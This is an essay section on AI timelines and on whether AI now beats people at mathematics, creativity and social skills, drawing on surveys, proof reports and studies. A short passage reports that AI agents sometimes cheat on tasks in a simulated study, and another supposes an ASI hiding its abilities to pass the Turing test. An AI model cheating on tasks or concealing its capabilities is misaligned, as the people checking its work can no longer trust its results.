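Few of the forecasts give a date for ASI itself. Most concern AGI or the automation of particular work, and the time from there to ASI depends on the obstacles above. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main forecasts in early 2026, including Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, mentioned earlier. The table adds an older survey by Müller and Bostrom and two more recent predictions.

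| Who made the forecast | When | Event | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, median | published 2016 | human-level AI | 50% chance by 2050, 90% by 2070 | Thorstad |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, median | 2022 | machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, median | 2023 | the same | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
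| Demis Hassabis | September 2025 | AGI | 5–10 years, so 2030–2035 | Windows Central |
| Prediction markets and compute-based models | early 2026 | AGI | 2030s | Sarma and colleagues |
| Some forecasters, including laboratory leaders | early 2026 | AGI | 1–4 years, so 2027–2030 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Extrapolation of recent trends | September 2026 | AI does AI research projects that take people months | mid-2028 | Chan and colleagues |

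The mid-2028 date is the easiest to check. According to Tadepalli, the length of software and research tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Going from one-day tasks to tasks that take a working month requires between four and five doublings, or about 19 months. Starting from autumn 2026, a system would reach that point in spring 2028. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that success on test tasks carries over to real research, where a half-finished or subtly wrong project may be worth very little.

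Forecasters have repeatedly brought their dates forward. The median in the survey by Grace and colleagues moved 13 years closer in a single year, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts that shift this much in a year are a weak basis for a plan that depends on one date. These revisions don't show that the newest forecasts are right, either. Almost no AGI predictions have been settled, so forecasters have little with which to check their calibration (whether events happen as often as their probabilities imply). The laboratory leaders with the shortest timelines also have products to sell.

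Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for signs that would make the later dates hard to defend, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% in August measures something slightly different, but it was up from 1% five months earlier.

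## Do machines now solve problems better than people?

In mathematics, AI has already outpaced some forecasts. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might settle it by 2050. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude. Within the next two weeks, AI also settled major problems in optimisation and in the mathematics of infinite-dimensional spaces. People contributed much more to some of these results than to others.

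### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed, in effect, that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. For the first trillion whole numbers, it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262 (Freedom Bunker, *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*, 2026). If Riemann was right, the error below *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) for all but small values of *x*. At a trillion, that is 1,000,000 × 27.6 / 25.1, or about 1.1 million. The actual error is far smaller, but the limit would also hold for numbers much too large to check by counting.

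Alpöge chose the approach, starting from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and the new proof replaces it with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Reports differ on who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with working out how long it had to be, while Freedom Bunker credits Claude with both. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

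His guidance probably mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis when asked to, though the attempt produced a related result. The model may also have improved between August and November, so his guidance may not explain the whole difference.

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before. He did not publish a conventional proof because a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day after the release, the non-profit that develops Lean announced "full confidence" in the proof. Eisenstadt and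 Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of MIT repeated the check on his own computer and had seen at least three more checks by other mathematicians.

### A five-page counterexample

The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. For example, one operator on the plane doubles each point's horizontal coordinate and triples its vertical one. Points on either axis stay on that axis, so each axis is an invariant subspace, and mathematicians can study the operator one axis at a time. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

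On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal model found the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. Nine days before finding the proof, Claude had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on an easier version of the problem. OpenAI's construction keeps its building blocks separate, whereas Claude's links copies of the same block through small perturbations. People therefore had a modest part in the final argument, though Claude had earlier work to draw on.

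Experts had good reason to distrust a short solution to this problem. In January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes but withdrew it after others found a gap within days. In 2023, Per Enflo posted another proof of "yes", which the new theorem contradicts. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt Claude's Lean code from its source files, and three separate proof checkers accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. Enflo and Charles Read had already shown in the 1980s that the answer was no for the wider class of Banach spaces, so a proof for that class would have added little.

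### Linear programming

Linear programming finds the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest delivery cost, when all the constraints are simple sums. For example, a depot might have at most 100 crates, and each clinic might need at least 20. Efficient algorithms have existed for decades, but their guaranteed maximum number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data. Changing a price from 3 to 3.14159265 could add steps even if the depots and clinics stayed the same. On 24 November, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, which means that its maximum number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

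The linear programming problem was one of the two big open problems in optimisation, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* OpenAI settled the other in the same batch by disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional flat-sided shape. Huiberts had not read the disproof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that a computer checked the batch's proofs, including the one for linear programming.

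OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked its model to do on the Hirsch problem or how far people steered it, Faisal adds, which makes the credit hard to divide. The model's results can still be compared with those of two open online collaborations run by the mathematician Gil Kalai, which worked on the Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and the sunflower conjecture in 2015 and 2016. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that neither group succeeded and that OpenAI's papers of 24 November resolved both conjectures. The model could draw on several more years of published mathematics than the two groups had, but so could anyone still working on the problems.

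A famous solution need not be useful. Huiberts mentions that the smallest Hirsch counterexample seems to have about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that the software people use avoids the problem with tricks the conjecture does not account for. The strongly polynomial algorithm may not speed up any real calculation either, since an excellent theoretical guarantee can still allow an enormous number of steps.

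### How often do the models fail?

Most reports are about successes. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published a collection of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts. Each took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model also failed on thousands of problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish those too. If there were 3,000 failures, the model would have solved fewer than one problem in five. That rate would still be extraordinary for open research problems, but a list of 700 successes gives a different impression.

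Some of the apparent successes were also wrong. OpenAI withdrew three papers within days after experts found a significant error, though Sutherland expects most of the others to be correct or fixable. OpenAI had computer-checked versions, written in Lean, of only about 42% of the main results, and the withdrawals are a reason to trust those results much more than the rest.

A mathematical result from Microsoft shows that people can still improve on what AI does alone. Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang used AI agents to prove the KLS conjecture of 1995, which says that the best flat cut through a high-dimensional convex body is never more than a fixed number of times worse than the best cut of any shape. The agents and researchers tried more than 100 approaches and found a promising criterion. The researchers then realized that they could improve the estimate by applying the criterion repeatedly,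 and showed that the accumulated errors stayed small. Attempts by AI alone with a similar computing budget failed, according to *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026), a Russian news report.

That kind of advantage may not last long. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, worked with AI for a year on a 1965 conjecture about cycling through arrangements of coloured objects by swapping neighbours, and together they produced a proof of about 150 pages. In March, he asked a model to solve the problem alone and got nothing useful. In September, he gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task without showing it the long proof, and within hours it produced the ideas for a proof of fewer than 30 pages, as IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) reports.

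The improvement came with a new model. A person who failed in March would have remembered the dead ends and perhaps returned to the problem in June with a better idea. Today's models still don't learn continually in this way.

### Knowing what has been proved

Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the problem they care about. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 5 December 2026) examined code that was supposed to prove that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Lean accepted all of the code, and the theorems were valid, but they did not imply the claimed result. In the audit, the accompanying program returned "undecided" on some small puzzles that have no solution.

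For harder subjects, judging the statement takes experts. In October, an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations at the heart of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. Five physicists took about two weeks to decide whether roughly a million lines of Lean matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The other half of the problem, the "mass gap", remains open, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". Given what happened to Tao's estimate for the Riemann hypothesis, that guess deserves only moderate weight.

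People can also notice an important result that a company has missed. While reading a long OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one intermediate step appeared to solve a problem about computer circuits that had been open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* says OpenAI had not announced this step as a separate result and specialists still have to verify it.

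### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Outside mathematics, much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to ability. Their main example is software. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and has to write a fix, which is checked with the project's own tests. Human reviewers selected a subset called SWE-bench Verified, on which the best systems scored nearly 80%.

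In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting those scores. It had audited 138 of the problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 (59.4%). Some tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official answers without searching for them, which suggests the answers were in the training data.

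Leaked answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct code lower it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so if nobody could fairly pass the 82 flawed ones, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. A model that scored 80% might have been close to perfect, or it might have remembered many of the answers. OpenAI chose to examine problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

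Landgrebe and Smith also point to SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is not public. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. They acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so leaks explain only part of the drop. Scores from the benchmark's release are also weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Their evidence from multiple-choice tests is stronger, because some commercial models could guess incorrect answer options that researchers had hidden from them, which is difficult without having seen the questions before.

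The objection about leaked answers is strong against benchmark scores but weak against new proofs. Claude could not have memorised the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, because nobody had found one. A model could still draw on leaked ideas, however. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas in its September work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI denies. If they were right, the model would deserve less credit, but the theorem would still be true. The nearest equivalent of a faulty test in Lean is a badly stated theorem. Outside experts can check for that, but they cannot search trillions of words of training text for every leaked answer.

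### Uneven capability

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV that AI is "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but can still fall short in common sense. He called its capabilities "spiky", but thought superintelligence could be only a year to 18 months away.

Proofs follow fixed rules, so success at them is weak evidence that a machine can handle unfamiliar interactive tasks, such as a new game without instructions, where much of the work is finding out the rules. It is even weaker evidence about physical work. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis might still be unable to find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which the Coffee Test described by McKee and colleagues requires.

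Agents also sometimes cheat on tasks, as they did at the simulated conference that Paglieri and colleagues studied. If an agent had a 4% chance of cheating on each task, independent of the others, the chance that it cheated at least once in 50 tasks would be 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. At 1% per task, it would be about 39%. Someone who gives an agent 50 tasks therefore needs a way to find any bad results, and how hard that is depends on the task.

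### Fast checks and slow checks

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its general form from 1939. The conjecture says that if a certain quantity calculated from a polynomial function is a nonzero constant, another polynomial function can undo the first. The counterexample was short enough for a social media post, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. A sceptic could check it by calculating the quantity and confirming that the function sends two different points to the same place, which means no other function can undo it.

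When ideas can be checked quickly, a machine can make up for poor judgement by trying many of them. The table shows how much this depends on the time each check takes, assuming that one idea in 1,000 works and that the machine tries ideas one after another.

| Time to check one idea | Illustrative problem | Ideas checked in a year | Average time to find one that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | a formula that a computer can test | 31.5 million | 17 minutes |
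| 1 hour | a change to a large program | 8,766 | 6 weeks |
| 1 week | a method for forecasting next week's cases | 52 | 19 years |
| 6 months | a vaccine, tested in a trial | 2 | 500 years |
| 10 years | a treatment meant to delay dementia | 1 every 10 years | 10,000 years |

Researchers can shorten the long waits by running trials side by side, but each trial needs its own money and volunteers, and they cannot use the results of one to design the others. They can test a new forecasting method quickly on hundreds of past weeks whose outcomes are known, but this shows how well it will work only as far as the future resembles those weeks.

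When each idea takes a long time to test, starting with good ideas matters much more than having many. If better judgement raised the success rate from one in 1,000 to one in ten, the vaccine search in the table would take five years instead of 500. Recent AI results in mathematics came from some mixture of good ideas and a great many attempts, and only the ability to produce good ideas would carry over to a field where each attempt takes months. Until the companies publish their failed attempts, nobody outside them can tell how much each factor contributed.

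Software falls in between. A program can pass all its tests today and fail next year when someone connects it to another system, so a quick test may only partly show whether it works. Public health decisions can be even harder to check, because nobody can observe after an epidemic how many people would have died if the schools had closed a week earlier.

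## Are machines as creative as people?

In fields where each idea takes months to test, a machine needs good ideas from the start, and people usually call the ability to produce them creativity. The primer by McKee and colleagues also includes creativity in its definition of ASI. Psychologists usually define creative thinking as producing ideas that are both novel and useful, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a research review by Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), uses this definition. It excludes both a random string of letters, which is useless, and a correct copy of Pythagoras's proof, which isn't novel.

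### How psychologists measure creativity

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for a common object such as a brick. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical answer and a paperweight as a more creative one. Human raters usually score the answers, so the result depends partly on their taste. It also depends on the object, since a bricklayer may know more uses for a brick without being more creative.

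The Divergent Association Task needs no raters. People write down ten words that differ from one another as much as possible, and a program compares all 45 pairs. It represents each word by a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it in a huge collection of text. Two words with very similar lists have a similarity close to 1, and unrelated words have a similarity close to 0. The formula is:

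score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

Suppose someone wrote only "cat", "dog" and "thimble", and the three pairs had similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average would be 0.33, giving a score of 67. If replacing "dog" with "glacier" made all three similarities 0.1, the score would rise to 90. In the data that Zhuo and colleagues used, 26,585 people averaged 80.86.

This score doesn't measure whether the words are useful. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) shows the problem by including two uncreative programs, one that picks random dictionary words and one that exploits knowledge of how to score well. The paper then tests a version of the task that also rewards appropriate answers. Smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers. Neither version tests whether someone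 can pick the best of their ideas, work on it for a year or notice a problem that others have missed.

### The average person and the most creative people

In *AGC-Bench*, the broadest study of recent models, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested 83 models on 67 sets of tasks, from brainstorming to humour. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored highest. On five of the tasks, including unusual uses, design problems and short stories, they also compared 80 models with 201 people. The best person scored 0.65 on a standardised scale and the best model 0.53.

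That lead is small, and a group of 201 has more chances than a group of 80 to produce an exceptional score. The scoring software measured only novelty and diversity. One small model ranked 69th of 80 on the broad benchmark but third on these five tasks, so the comparison with people may reward unusual wording as much as good ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 came out after the study and might do better.

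Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, used a much larger human sample. They gave the ten-word task to models released between January 2023 and June 2025 and compared 500 lists from each with lists from 100,000 people. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of human lists, and the top tenth scored even higher.

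The comparison with the top tenth is somewhat unfair to the models, because people's best lists partly reflect luck, whereas each model's score is an average of its good and bad lists. A fairer method is to count how many individual AI answers match the top tenth of human answers. In a study of 14 models, only 0.28% did, according to the University of Essex's *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (2025). By definition, 10% of human answers reach that level, so people are about 36 times as likely to produce an answer that good.

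The results in *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) are less favourable to the models, even on average. The study covered 9,198 people and 215,542 AI responses and put people slightly ahead, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). The preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, also reports a human lead at the top end.

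Most other studies put AI ahead of the average person. In an early study, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) found that GPT-4 outscored 151 people on three tests. Huang and colleagues point out that some of this advantage comes from giving more answers. A model that lists 50 uses for a brick will probably include a more original one than a person who lists five. When researchers limited the AI in advance to as many answers as people gave, its advantage was moderate. The models may also have seen answers to the classic tests in training, because the tests are old.

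Larger models do better, but with diminishing returns, as Zhuo and colleagues found in 35 models ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Instructions can matter too. Beaty and colleagues found that telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised scores about four times as much as switching on step-by-step reasoning did in ten models. A model's default answers may therefore understate what it can do.

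### Blind comparisons of writing

Readers can judge value more directly than a word-distance formula can. On 9 March 2026, The New York Times published a blind quiz that set passages by Claude Opus 4.5 against passages by writers such as Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Hilary Mantel, as Tures describes in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* Readers struggled to tell consistently which were which, according to SmarterX. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test with eight stories of about 350 words. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories and could not reliably identify them.

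The writer Ben Mauk objected to the quiz on the grounds that a few good sentences do not make a good novel. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared AI and professional translations of 15 recent novels, using longer passages, and found a different result. Readers of long opening excerpts could not reliably identify the AI version, but in close reading they significantly preferred the human one. The study had only 15 readers, and translation does not require inventing the plot or the characters.

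The most detailed comparison of AI with trained writers is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

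In one version, the models received only instructions and sample passages. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on an author's complete works. The table gives the odds of readers choosing the AI passage relative to the odds of their choosing the human one. Values above 1 mean that readers were more likely to choose the AI passage.

| AI version and question | Trained writers | General readers |
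|---|---|---|
| Prompted: better writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Prompted: closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 (no clear preference) |
| Fine-tuned: better writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |

These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Trained writers chose the AI passage about 58% of the time (a ratio of 1.87), and general readers chose it about 70% of the time (5.42). The general readers also hardly agreed with one another, so their preference is an average over very different tastes.

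In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular literary devices. The prompted models' clichés bothered the trained writers much more than the general readers, and fine-tuning largely removed those clichés.

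Fine-tuning taught the model to write in somebody else's voice. The experiment is good evidence that AI can write well in an existing style, but it gives little evidence about whether AI could develop its own. The human writers were imitating too, which may not be what they do best.

### Research ideas before and after testing

In a study of 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories, the agents did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer novel concepts, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of the best solutions that AI agents had found to AI research problems and, after manual review, classed only three (1.2%) as novel. Most of the solutions combined established techniques. A figure for human engineers on the same problems would help, because most of their solutions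 might be conventional too.

A large, blind study by Si and colleagues had earlier seemed to show the opposite. Experts rated research ideas from AI as more novel than ideas from other experts. The AI had produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from either humans or AI. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. The table shows how much the scores changed, using figures from *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

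| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas led on effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83 on paper but trailed by 4.13 to 4.78 once researchers had tried them. The final difference was not statistically significant, so the AI ideas were not clearly worse. They probably lost their lead because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work. A tournament that ranks thousands of untested ideas will tend to select those that look good on paper, which makes later disappointment more likely. The ideas came from models that are now at least a year and a half old, but the study is still a reason not to judge any model's ideas before someone has tested them.

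### Better individual work, less variety

Help from AI can improve each person's work and still make a group less creative. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers received ideas from AI. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative and better written than those of people who worked alone, but the AI-assisted stories were more alike.

Less variety can lower a group's chance of solving a problem. Suppose 20 people each propose a solution, and each idea has a 10% chance of working. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. If everyone consults the same AI and they produce only five different ideas, the chance falls to 41%. The AI would have to raise each idea's chance of working from 10% to about 34% to make up for the lost variety.

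Consulting several companies' models adds less variety than it used to. Patel and colleagues gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 the Alternative Uses Task and 100 everyday open-ended requests. They measured the difference in meaning between answers from different companies' models, with 0 for identical answers. On alternative uses, the average difference fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, even though the task asks for unexpected answers. On everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some of the fall might come from similar wording and layout, because the software compared whole answers.

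Patel and colleagues cite evidence that better prompts alone do not prevent the sameness, but that more skilful use of AI might produce better results. Teams of AI agents can also produce very good ideas. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams on six problem-solving tasks. The AI teams' ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on average, which would put their average idea above about 93% of the human teams' ideas if the scores followed a bell curve. This does not contradict Doshi and Hauser, since very good ideas can still be similar to one another.

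A new experiment at Penn State compared 72 people working with AI to 68 pairs of people. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A* that the people working with AI produced more, but that the human pairs had more diverse ideas, and that this advantage grew as the pairs continued to work together.

### Is a machine-made proof creative?

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a good metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within existing rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and discovered new kinds of geometry.

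Huang and colleagues judge that language models' output is mainly combinational, with limited exploration and almost no sign of transformation. Their literature search ended in June 2026, and their view of exploration already looks out of date, at least for mathematics. A proof from accepted axioms is exploration in Boden's sense, and AI has since found proofs and counterexamples that specialists had missed for decades. Transformation is harder to assess, as Beaty and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark needs a scoring rule set in advance, but a transformational idea might change what people consider a good answer.

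Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem was creative by the usual definition, because it was new and settled a question mathematicians had cared about for decades. Claude built on an earlier construction by OpenAI, but most researchers build on earlier work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an analysis of almost 18 million papers, which found that the most cited ones combined conventional knowledge with an unusual pairing of earlier work.

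Huang and colleagues also set out the case against calling AI creative. A language model has no intentions, does not understand what it has written, and has no body or experience of the world to draw on. It does not consciously judge its ideas, because its self-criticism is also generated text. If creativity requires any of these things, a machine can produce a novel and valuable theorem without being creative.

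These objections concern how the theorem came about, so proving another theorem could not resolve them. They matter for whether Claude deserves admiration, but much less for whether a system counts as ASI, because most definitions of ASI are based on results.

A stronger reservation is that people had posed the question and invented the concepts needed to state it. The abstraction barrier, if it exists, would limit models to such inherited concepts. If a machine came up with a new concept or question that mathematicians found worth years of work, that would be much better evidence of transformational creativity than another solution to a famous problem.

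## Do machines match people's social skills?

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence also requires social skills, which a proof checker can't verify. These include at least four abilities: reasoning about emotions, passing as a person, persuading people, and sustaining cooperation or care over months and years. Someone can have some of these without the others. A con artist, for example, may be good at reading, charming and persuading people but bad at sustaining a friendship.

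### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists test knowledge of emotions with short written scenarios. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who is losing his job starts crying ten minutes before your next meeting. The options include offering to talk another day and listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late.

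In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores used for comparison come from the studies in which psychologists originally validated the tests.

| What the test asks | Questions publicly available? | Models | People |
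|---|---|---|---|
| What someone in a distressing situation should do | Yes | 78% | 52% |
| Which emotion a situation causes, or the reverse | Yes | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a longer story describes | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| How to handle your own emotions at work | No, under copyright | 86% | 56% |
| How to handle another person's emotions at work | No, under copyright | 75% | 45% |
| Average | | 81% | 56% |

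The models' training data may have included some of the questions. If memorisation explained their lead, it should be largest on the three tests with public questions. Instead, the lead was 18 to 26 points on those tests and 30 points on each of the two copyrighted ones, although copyrighted text can still end up in training data. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as hard overall as the originals, though some were much easier or harder.

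The human test-takers were mostly students and online workers, between 112 and 200 per test, so the result shows that models from 2024 beat average people, but not how they compare with experienced nurses or therapists. The correct answers also come from experts or psychological theories, mostly Western ones, so a high score means agreement with those sources.

Schlegel and colleagues also mention a 2023 study that used real questions from patients in an online forum. Raters scored ChatGPT's replies above physicians' replies for both quality and empathy. The physicians were answering strangers online, where doctors may be less attentive than in other settings.

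### The Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23% of the time.

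Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating particular individuals, notes that this prediction was separate from the test, though people often treat it as the pass mark. GPT-4.5 would meet it easily, since its interrogators were right only 27% of the time. Models also passed in 15-minute conversations in later work by Jones and Bergen, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

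Machines' success depends on the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a model that passed in Finland but leaves open whether it would pass in other social settings. Speech has been harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged 87% of real speakers' English responses to be human, compared with 38% for the best machine and 26% for GPT-4o. Current voice systems may do better than these older ones.

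One objection is that the interrogators were ordinary people, who are easy to fool. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing deliberately chose ordinary people as judges because he thought experts were biased against machines and wanted a pass to mark a change in public opinion. This is a fair account of Turing's purpose, but it means that the result depends on what the public expects a person to sound like.

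The larger problem is that the test rewards imitation. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more capable. A machine that answered every question instantly and perfectly would be recognized as a machine, so an ASI might fail unless it hid its abilities. Passing matters a good deal for fraud and for trust between strangers online, but it is weak evidence that a machine has strong social skills.

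### Contests with expert persuaders

Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. The most thorough comparison, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

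The researchers gave the human experts money and time to prepare, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
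| 19 professional canvassers | topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | another 8 hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The two columns add up to slightly different totals because the last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the other rows pool several experiments. No individual did better than the AI by more than chance would explain. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

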